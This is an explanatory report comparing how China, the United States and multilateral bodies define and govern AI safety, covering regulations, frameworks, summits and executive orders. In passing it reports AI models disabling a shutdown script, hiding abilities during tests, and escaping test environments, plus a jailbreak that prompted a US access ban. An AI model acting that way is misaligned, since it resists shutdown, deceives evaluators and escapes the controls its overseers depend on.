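# AI safety governance in international AI cooperation: what China, the United States, the European Union and multilateral bodies mean by it

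## The four parts of AI cooperation and the meanings of safety

AI safety governance is the rules, institutions and procedures that governments and companies use to try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. Since 2023 it has been a subject of diplomacy as well as domestic law. Governments hold summits on it, sign declarations and test AI models together, and in July 2026 a group of 29 countries signed a treaty to found an organisation for AI cooperation. Governments often describe the same work in different terms. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China and a channel for "SI incidents", as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two items as an "AI Dialogue" and a channel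 for "AI incidents".

The meaning of "safety" matters more than the name of the technology. Some governments use the word for controlling online content, and others for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. It can also mean certifying products, protecting individual rights or spreading AI more fairly among countries. A government that joins a "safety" project may therefore find that its partners have different aims.

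### Four parts of cooperation

International work on AI falls roughly into policy dialogue, technological collaboration, safety governance and inclusive applications.

Policy dialogue means organised talks between governments about AI rules and risks, with no obligation to agree. China and Britain held such talks in Beijing on 20 May 2025. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the head of the ministry's arms control department chaired for China and the director of the Foreign Office's international science and technology department for Britain. China's planning commission, its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also sent officials. The choice of chairs suggests that China's foreign ministry treats AI as an arms control issue and Britain's treats it as a science issue, though job titles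 are weak evidence of policy.

Technological collaboration is joint research, testing, standards work or open-source development across borders. Xinhua's *让人工智能成为造福全人类的国际公共产品* (2026) ("Make AI an international public good that benefits all humanity") gives an example from Chengdu, where the Hailier Group, the University of Ioannina in Greece and a Sichuan maker of humanoid robots agreed to build a joint laboratory for embodied intelligence (AI that acts in the physical world through robots and other machines).

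Safety governance, as a part of AI cooperation, is shared work on rules and on ways to find out whether a system is dangerous. In November 2024 the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites the network as the setting for joint tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Joint tests are also technological collaboration, so one activity can belong to two parts of cooperation.

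Inclusive applications are efforts to make AI tools usable and affordable for countries and groups that lack them. For example, the China Meteorological Administration offers other countries an AI weather-warning system called MAZU. Science and Technology Daily's *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance Released* (2026) reports that seven countries have a localised version and more than 40 have access through the cloud. People's Daily Online's *人工智能合作赋能构建周边命运共同体* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised in July 2026 to put MAZU to use in 30 countries. He presumably meant local installations, since more than 40 countries already have cloud access. Using AI to warn people of storms makes them safer, but whether the AI itself is safe is a separate question, and the two are easily confused when one programme includes both.

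The four parts are a way to sort programmes, but many official documents mix them. The white paper described by Science and Technology Daily comes fairly close to using the same four. Renmin University's AI school and a centre for cooperation with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation compiled it with 24 other institutions, including a centre under China's planning commission. They propose four paths: sharing technological capabilities, cooperation in sectors that affect people's livelihoods, coordination of security governance, and capacity building, which means the training, equipment and advice that let a country use or govern AI on its own. There is no separate path for talks between governments. The newspaper gives two examples of security and governance cooperation, neither of which involves testing an AI system for danger: a legal language model that Renmin University opened to an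 alliance of law schools, and joint legal research with nearly 30 schools.

Other documents divide the field differently. China's action plan of July 2026 has eight areas, which Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists as data, computing power, ecosystems, industry, talent, rules and standards, governance, and ethics. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as four priorities the same month, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Before that UN meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a global roadmap whose first pillar, "Managing AI risks", included a common framework for testing frontier models. In a statement from ITU (2025), the UN's telecommunications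 agency, the co-chairs of its governance dialogue put standards and safety tools eighth, after environmental sustainability and applications in health and farming. To judge how much safety work goes on, one therefore has to look at the activities rather than at where "safety" appears in a list.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

In English, safety usually means freedom from accidents and security means protection from threats. If an AI controller misreads a sensor and shuts down part of a power grid, that is a safety failure. It is a security failure if an intruder causes the same blackout by feeding the controller false readings. The distinction matters to institutions because engineers and product regulators usually handle safety, while intelligence and cyber agencies handle security.

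Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. The Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2023, uses it in several senses within a few paragraphs. The text opens with a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" concept of *anquan*, a phrase about relations between states, and gives *anquan* equal weight with development. It makes the *anquan* of society a precondition for developing AI. It also asks countries to improve the *anquan* of the technology, alongside its reliability, controllability and fairness. An engineer would read the last use as safety or cybersecurity, while the others concern states and social order. China was still using this wording in November 2025, when it submitted the same initiative to a UN commission (China, 2025).

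Translators from Chinese have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they choose differently. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh give the English name of a Chinese regulatory document as the "AI Safety Governance Framework" but elsewhere write "safety and security". Global Times, writing about the July 2026 plan, referred to cooperation on "AI security and governance". An English reader who compares such texts may mistake a difference in translation for a change of policy. A translation that uses "safety" throughout can also obscure that a passage is about state security.

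Chinese leaders also use the vocabulary of security to criticise others. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked that AI be "secure and controllable" and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). People's Daily's *人工智能应该是造福全人类的国际公共产品* (2026) ("AI should be an international public good that benefits all humanity") accuses unnamed countries of turning technology, data and standards into security matters. The Chinese term for this, 泛安全化, contains *anquan*, the same word China uses for the security it wants more of.

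### Kinds of harm

It is easier to compare programmes by the harm they address than by the word they use. Five kinds recur.

An accident happens when a system fails and nobody intended harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of a working system to hurt someone, and China's 2023 initiative seeks to stop misuse by terrorists, extremists and cross-border criminal groups. Loss of human control means a system acts in ways its operators cannot correct or halt. Harm to rights covers discrimination, intrusion on privacy and unfair decisions about individuals, and it can occur even when a system works as its owner wished. A threat to public order is damage to social stability or to the political system. The 2023 initiative addresses this kind of harm when it opposes using AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social system and social order" (社会制度及社会秩序).

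These categories overlap. A forged video of a candidate is misuse, and it may also violate that person's rights and disrupt an election. Some of the categories also conflict. If a government treats criticism of itself as a threat to public order, its critics will see protection against that threat as a harm to their rights. Better testing would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides would interpret the same result differently.

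Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the World Internet Conference's report of November 2026, use a different set of five risk groups: misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; "social cognition" and structural effects, such as those on jobs and schooling; and catastrophic and existential risks. The last group includes loss of control, deception and self-replication by AI systems. Harm to rights has no separate group, although their definition of an AI incident includes infringement of rights. They judge that the first three groups have already caused considerable harm, while researchers understand too little about what would trigger a catastrophe. They still ask for tests of dangerous capabilities before release, because the consequences could be hard to reverse.

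Counts of past incidents are a poor guide to which harms deserve priority. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite an OECD monitor whose records rose from about 400 incidents in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. More than 60 percent involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The monitor relies on news coverage, so its total grows with press interest in AI as well as with harm, and it omits incidents the press does not report.

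### Types of instrument

Governments address these harms through four types of text. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, is an agreement that binds the states that ratify it. A statute, such as the European Union's AI Act, is a law that a legislature passes and that courts and regulators can enforce within its territory. Soft law consists of declarations, codes and principles that states or firms endorse but cannot be compelled to follow. A technical standard is an agreed specification for building, testing or documenting a product, and it is voluntary until a law or contract requires it.

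The legal form of a text does not determine how ambitious it is. A treaty can oblige its parties to do little more than meet. Soft law can be ambitious on paper, as in the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which the UK government published. Its signatories called in a single sentence for safety, innovation, inclusivity, democratic values, the rule of law, human rights, privacy and an end to digital divides, without binding themselves to any of these goals.

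Researchers disagree about whether having so many overlapping texts is a weakness. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, consider a central world body premature. They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic finds another route when one link fails, and they value duplicated efforts as natural experiments. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh see the overlap as fragmentation and want a system centred on the United Nations. Kerry and colleagues have the better case on speed, since small groups with shared interests can start before everyone agrees. Their case is weaker on coverage, because a country outside those groups has no say in rules that may affect it through trade.

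### Five questions for any programme

The same five questions apply to a treaty, a summit declaration and a company code.

1. Which harms does it cover? Omissions count. Qiao and colleagues call military AI an important part of safety governance and then leave it out of their report.
2. Whose safety does it protect? The answer may be the user of a product, the public, a government or humanity at large. Xi's objection in Shanghai to "placing one country's security over that of others" is an argument about this question.
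3. Who must act? China's 2023 initiative invites governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, civil groups and individual citizens to take part. An invitation that wide leaves no one in particular answerable.
4. What is binding? A single programme can hold both kinds of clause, and the verbs ("shall", "should", "welcomes") usually show which is which.
5. How does anyone check compliance? This is where practice is thinnest. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries from public information up to 31 August 2026 and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public documents can miss confidential work, so the true figure may be higher, but an arrangement that stays secret gives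 other countries nothing to check.

### Chronology, November 2023 to December 2026

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists several of the earlier multilateral steps, and People's Daily several of the Chinese ones.

- November 2023: Britain hosts the Bletchley summit, where 28 governments and the EU endorse a declaration on AI safety; Washington announces an AI safety institute, a week after London announced its own, as Computer Weekly reported.
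- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold government talks on AI, the last for two years, according to Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*.
- May 2024: France and China issue a joint declaration on AI governance.
- 21 May 2024: Ten countries and the EU sign the Seoul Declaration; Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* names them, and China is not among them.
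- July 2024: The African Union adopts its Continental AI Strategy.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- September 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, which promises a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- November 2024: The United States launches the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco.
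- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- May 2025: China and Britain hold their AI dialogue in Beijing.
- June 2025: The US Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- July 2025: China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes a world AI cooperation organisation.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly sets up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
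- September 2025: China proposes an initiative for applying AI across economies, with the full text in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025).
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- May 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI.
- 1 July 2026: The UN Scientific Panel publishes its preliminary report.
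- 6 July 2026: The first Global Dialogue opens in Geneva.
- 16 July 2026: Representatives of 29 countries sign the agreement that founds the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as recorded in Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity*.
- 17 July 2026: Xi presents WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China issues its eight-area action plan.
- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree on a dialogue and an incident channel.
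- 16 October 2026: The General Assembly's president appoints co-chairs for the next Global Dialogue, which the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page sets for 3–4 May 2027 in New York.
- October 2026: China releases a progress report on its capacity-building plan and invites more countries into WAICO, according to People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).
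- November 2026: The World Internet Conference publishes its assessment of 24 countries.

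## China: security and development as one policy

China regulated AI at home before it proposed rules for other countries, and its international proposals keep much of its domestic approach. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates online content. It began regulating AI through that work, and its first AI rules deal mostly with the content a system may show the public.

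### Duties on companies

In July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. The law firm White & Case calls them China's first specific administrative regulation of such services. The measures cover services for the public in China, so a model that a laboratory keeps in-house is outside their scope, however capable it is. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC. This duty depends on the service's likely effect on the public, so even a weak chatbot can fall under it if it has many users.

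The assessment mostly tests the model's answers. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the procedure in a February 2024 technical document and listed 31 risks in five groups. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and reviewers must find at least 90 percent of the answers acceptable. In a general paragraph, TC260 tells providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

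Since September 2025, providers have also had to label what their systems generate. Users get a visible or audible notice, and the file's metadata carries a mark so that other platforms can recognise the content as AI-generated.

Newer rules regulate more of how people use AI. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies published a regulation on AI companions, in force since 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, compares it with the December 2025 draft. The draft covered all "human-like" AI, but the final text covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction and leaves out tutoring bots and office assistants. The agencies also dropped a requirement that a human take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user speaks of suicide. The provider must now intervene suitably and notify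 a guardian or emergency contact. The rules for minors became stricter. Companies may not offer them a virtual partner or family member, and users under 14 need a parent's consent.

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) jointly issued opinions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The title pairs "standardized application" with "innovative development" (AppSec Adventures, *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, 2026). Developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). The agencies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws.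 In China, "opinions" direct policy but usually carry no penalties of their own, so these are weaker than the companion rules.

China also has rules for AI research. Measures that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026 require universities, institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. According to Concordia AI, the draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this exception. The measures' effect will depend heavily on standards for the reviewers, which two state-affiliated institutes have yet to write.

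China has no general AI law that unites these texts. The law firm Bird & Bird describes the regime as a patchwork of laws, regulations, policies and standards. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The Framework is the closest thing China has to an official list of AI risks. TC260 has issued it every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance, and the list has changed quickly.

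TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use or abuse (China Media Project, 2024). Biased training data belongs to the first type and deepfake fraud to the second. Version 1.0 already included the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also included loss of control, but listed it last under "ethical risks" and treated it as a matter for the future. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out an AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control.

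Version 2.0, of September 2025, added a third type, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society, such as changes in employment. It also rewrote the passages on extreme harm. Those on loss of control now describe a sudden "leap" in intelligence after which an AI might gather resources and seek power, and "trusted application, preventing loss of control" became one of the Framework's governing principles. According to the Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained this principle as protection against threats to human survival. The passages on weapons warn that extremists could extract the necessary knowledge from a model, especially one connected to a search system, and so defeat existing controls. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identified abuse of open-source models and loss of control as the growing concerns,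 but found that content remained a central one.

TC260 published the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. The preface says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether its pace and direction will escape human foresight and control. The framework still lists loss of control among the derivative risks, but it now also lists related behaviour among the defects of present models. A text box describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. In two years TC260 went from treating loss of control as a remote hypothesis to listing reported incidents. Those reports came largely from laboratories and evaluators outside China, so part of the change reflects what foreign developers chose to publish.

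Other entries show how broad *anquan* can be. TC260 lists "illegal information" among a model's harmful outputs, and in Chinese law that includes political content. It also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk, because they can cut off access to chips, software and tools. An American official would call the same controls a security measure. At the end of October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter analysed China's own new AI export controls.

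The drafters are more even-handed about open and closed models. They criticize closed models, which include the leading American systems, because outsiders cannot audit their safety rules. They also write that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. This second criticism applies to China's own industry, which makes the best open models.

The Framework sets out tasks for developers, service providers and users, with separate guidance for building, deploying, operating and using a system. It is not binding by itself, and it matters mainly because TC260, which drafted it, also writes the technical standards that regulators use. In spring 2026, TC260 took a similar approach to AI agents, with a 90-page study that covers 11 threats and proposes eight new standards.

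Outside checks on AI developers are limited. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards allow a developer to commission a third-party safety assessment and envisage outside bodies testing open models. They do not provide for independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure the American developer Anthropic has advocated.

### Development and security

Chinese officials rarely mention AI security without also mentioning development. TC260 gives the two equal weight in the Framework's opening principle, then in the same sentence calls innovation the "first task" and risk prevention the starting point and the goal. This wording avoids ranking them, which helps TC260 because it has to satisfy both regulators and industry. It also reflects a consistent view that security requires strong technology and development requires order.

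Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out this view in a September 2026 essay. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, analyses it in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Chen's remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring, and more technology made in China. He did not propose slower development. In Lee's reading, Chen sees security as the political condition that lets development continue.

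The companion regulation also combines security with development. Officials narrowed its rules, renamed a chapter on "service regulation" to "service promotion and regulation", and added childcare to the uses they encourage. The Framework likewise recommends regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a company may make mistakes without the usual consequences. In both cases, the officials who limit a technology also promote it. This can produce rules that companies are able to follow, but it also gives regulators a reason to compromise on safety when it is expensive.

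The pairing also helps explain Beijing's response to proposals to slow AI down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" with China's cooperation. Lee reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms. If China counts falling behind as a security risk, a pause that preserves an American lead makes it less safe by its own definition. This objection would be weaker against a pause that left the two countries level.

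### Sovereignty and the proposals abroad

The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 applied several of these ideas to international cooperation. It calls for testing based on risk level, as the domestic rules later did, and supports UN talks on an international institution for AI. It also asks suppliers of AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their social system.

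Sovereignty here means that each government decides what counts as harmful on its own territory. This protects China's content rules from foreign objections. It also appeals to smaller states that do not want Washington, Brussels or Beijing to write their rules. According to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), a July 2026 action plan prepared under the guidance of China's industry ministry and others similarly asks countries to adopt approaches to AI ethics suited to their own circumstances.

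The sovereignty principle makes it harder to verify that AI systems are safe. A dangerous model can harm people in other countries, whose governments would want to know how its developer tested it. If each state is the sole judge of its own systems, those governments depend on what that state chooses to disclose. China could agree to foreign inspection without giving up sovereignty, as states do under arms control treaties, but neither the 2023 initiative nor the later plan proposes it.

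China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) turned the initiative into a programme in July 2025. It has 13 headings, which in shortened form are:

1. Seizing the opportunities of AI
2. Innovation
3. Use of AI across industries
4. Digital infrastructure
5. An open and diverse ecosystem, including open-source communities
6. High-quality data
7. Energy and the environment
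8. Standards and norms
9. Early adoption by the public sector
10. AI safety governance
11. Carrying out the UN's Global Digital Compact
12. Capacity building
13. Governance with many kinds of participants

Safety is the tenth of the plan's 13 headings, after infrastructure, open source, data and standards, and before capacity building. The order may not be a ranking, since capacity building, a constant theme of Chinese diplomacy, comes later still, but the proportions are more informative. Only the safety heading is about preventing harm from AI systems, while more than half concern building, supplying or using them. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the American National Standards Institute's summary of the plan, mentions security only alongside data quality.

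The requests under the safety heading are fairly concrete. The ministry asks for a system of risk tests, shared information about threats, emergency response and ways to trace AI services. But the plan is soft law. The ministry names no body to run the tests, sets no date, and phrases every clause as an appeal to "all parties".

Standards give China a more practical way to influence AI abroad, because a foreign manufacturer can adopt one without any government signing an agreement. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects, including data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. China's market regulator also says that China and several other countries have drafted a guideline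 on deepfakes, model "poisoning" and other risks of generative AI. The regulator calls it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The totals show where China has put effort, but not how many countries or companies use the standards.

### The statements of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards for every stage of an AI system from development to deployment. Before this, the prospects for a general law had looked uncertain. Three groups of legal scholars had published drafts by April, the latest a 13-page "basic law" from Nanjing University, but that month state media published two articles opposing a unified law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe".

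The announcement combines safety with industrial policy, as Chinese policy usually does. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the legislation would cover the resources AI depends on, including data and computing power, and regulate important applications. Officials also promised to monitor job losses and protect affected workers. They gave no timetable. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* had described recommendations for each stage of the AI life cycle a year earlier, so the life-cycle approach was not new. But the Framework is only guidance, and a law can make a standard compulsory.

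About two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes another passage, on an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The Carnegie Endowment's Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

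The essay's claims were close to what TC260 had written in September. They were news mainly because they appeared in *Qiushi*, which Party officials read for guidance on doctrine, while engineers and compliance staff read TC260's framework. However, jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The essay also does not call for slower development.

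### How far extreme risk has become policy

Some observers conclude that Beijing now takes extreme risk seriously enough to act on it. Their best evidence is that the idea has spread through the state. Loss of control entered a technical document in 2024 and became a principle in 2025. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai of "intrinsic and derivative risks", which are the Framework's categories. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Two months later, TC260 repeated that passage almost word for word in version 3.0. Officials at several levels were using the same language, and ministries find it hard to ignore a phrase that Xi has used.

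MIRI's collection as a whole is weaker evidence. The institute campaigns on the danger of superhuman AI and chose statements that show China's willingness to cooperate. Most are speeches, declarations or the opinions of individual scientists, which bind nobody. The May opinions on agents are better evidence, because they tell developers to include ways to interrupt a system. China also has practical reasons for concern. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times reports.

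Lee argues that information control and rapid adoption still dominate China's AI policy. Chen's essay listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, and warned that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest. The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee finds no comparable backing for the officials and researchers who work on extreme risk. She writes that the pressing danger for a Chinese company is a violation involving politically sensitive content, which can lose it future business. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results.

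Lee's think tank works on technological competition with China, which may bias her account, but Chinese sources support part of her case. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated Chinese institute that acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly general AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The report came out in late 2025, before models broke out of tests and into real outside systems, and the institute might rank the risk higher today. The institute had also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, so it was not neglecting all extreme risks.

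The law supports Lee's reading for now. Registration, labelling and the ban on virtual partners for children are compulsory, while the passages on loss of control and weapons are mostly in guidance. But the 2026 texts show a real change in what officials consider plausible, and Chinese guidance has often come before regulation. The standards announced in November offer a fairly clear test. If they require developers to check models for dangerous abilities before release, and let a regulator block the release of a model that fails, rules on extreme risk will have the same legal force that content controls have had since 2023.

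## The United States: testing, national security and exports

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. Presidents have set policy mostly through executive orders, which direct federal agencies. A new president can revoke these orders, so what the government means by safety can change with an election. In 2023 federal officials used the word for a wide range of harms to people, including discrimination and loss of privacy. By late 2026 they were mainly asking whether a model could help someone attack computer systems or make a weapon, and they kept much of this work secret.

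### Safety as risk management

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, set out the older view in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, with four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital considering software that ranks patients by urgency would decide who is responsible for the system, identify whom it could affect, measure its errors and bias, and then reduce the risks or drop the software. NIST defined "safe" narrowly, as not endangering life, health, property or the environment. It listed safety as one feature of trustworthy AI, alongside security, privacy and fairness.

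President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, covered similar topics. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, mentions privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs alongside innovation and competition. Most of the order instructed federal agencies. Its main requirements for companies concerned reporting. Developers of very large models had to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests, and cloud providers were to report foreign customers who trained such models.

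Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. NIST's framework survived because it predated the order and had always been voluntary. Trump kept Washington's existing preference for voluntary rules but changed the list of harms that policy addressed. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation comparing policy documents from 2017 to 2024, describes the American approach in those years as market-driven, with voluntary frameworks and bilateral partnerships.

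### The Action Plan and CAISI

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, calls the plan "explicitly deregulatory" and lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. The plan's security measures included export controls on AI hardware, tests of frontier models and voluntary work with industry. It also required NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework.

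A month earlier, the Commerce Department had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* maintains that only the name changed, not the main goal. This is fair about the tests, since the old institute also tested for cyber and biological risks. But Lutnick also told CAISI to protect American companies from "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments, which a safety institute would not normally do.

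CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available before release since 2024, and many other leading developers joined later. CAISI cannot demand a model or stop its release.

CAISI can also test any model that a developer has made public, including Chinese ones. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It measured the models' skills, how easily an attacker could hijack agents built on them, and how often their answers repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. American testers therefore look at political content, as China's regulators do, but they do so to warn customers, and a poor result does not keep a model off the market.

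Such published results were useful to other governments, which could read them without an agreement with Washington. Publication apparently stopped in June 2026. Value the Markets reports that the White House's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to halt public reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security. Senator Budd, a Republican, took the reports of this instruction seriously enough to write to the administration about them (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

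### The executive order of June 2026

As late as March 2026, the White House opposed new oversight. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a proposal to Congress that would protect children who use AI, override state AI laws and create no new regulator. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that by late May the White House had an order ready and had invited technology executives to the signing, but then postponed it. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies one major difference between the leaked draft and the final text, which cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

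Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Much of it is about defending computer systems. The Treasury, for example, had to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate their search for software flaws and the repairs. The part on new models works in three steps:

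1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model's hacking abilities reach a classified threshold. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

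In the order's second step, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners receive the model, so the government may have it for considerably longer than 30 days before the public does. News reports often shorten this step to "30 days before release".

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help make a pathogen, or that resisted its operators' control, would not be covered on those grounds. The order also moves responsibility from civilian to security agencies. It gives the NSA the decision and NIST a consulting role, and it does not mention CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside validation. Secrecy makes this harder to correct because developers and allied laboratories cannot repeat the tests.

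Trump also included a disclaimer. Nothing in the section on new models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not check its customers' nationalities that evening.

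The government appears to have acted in response to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic understood that someone had asked Fable to read code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but officials published no evidence that would let anyone test it. The company agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a transparent and fair process.

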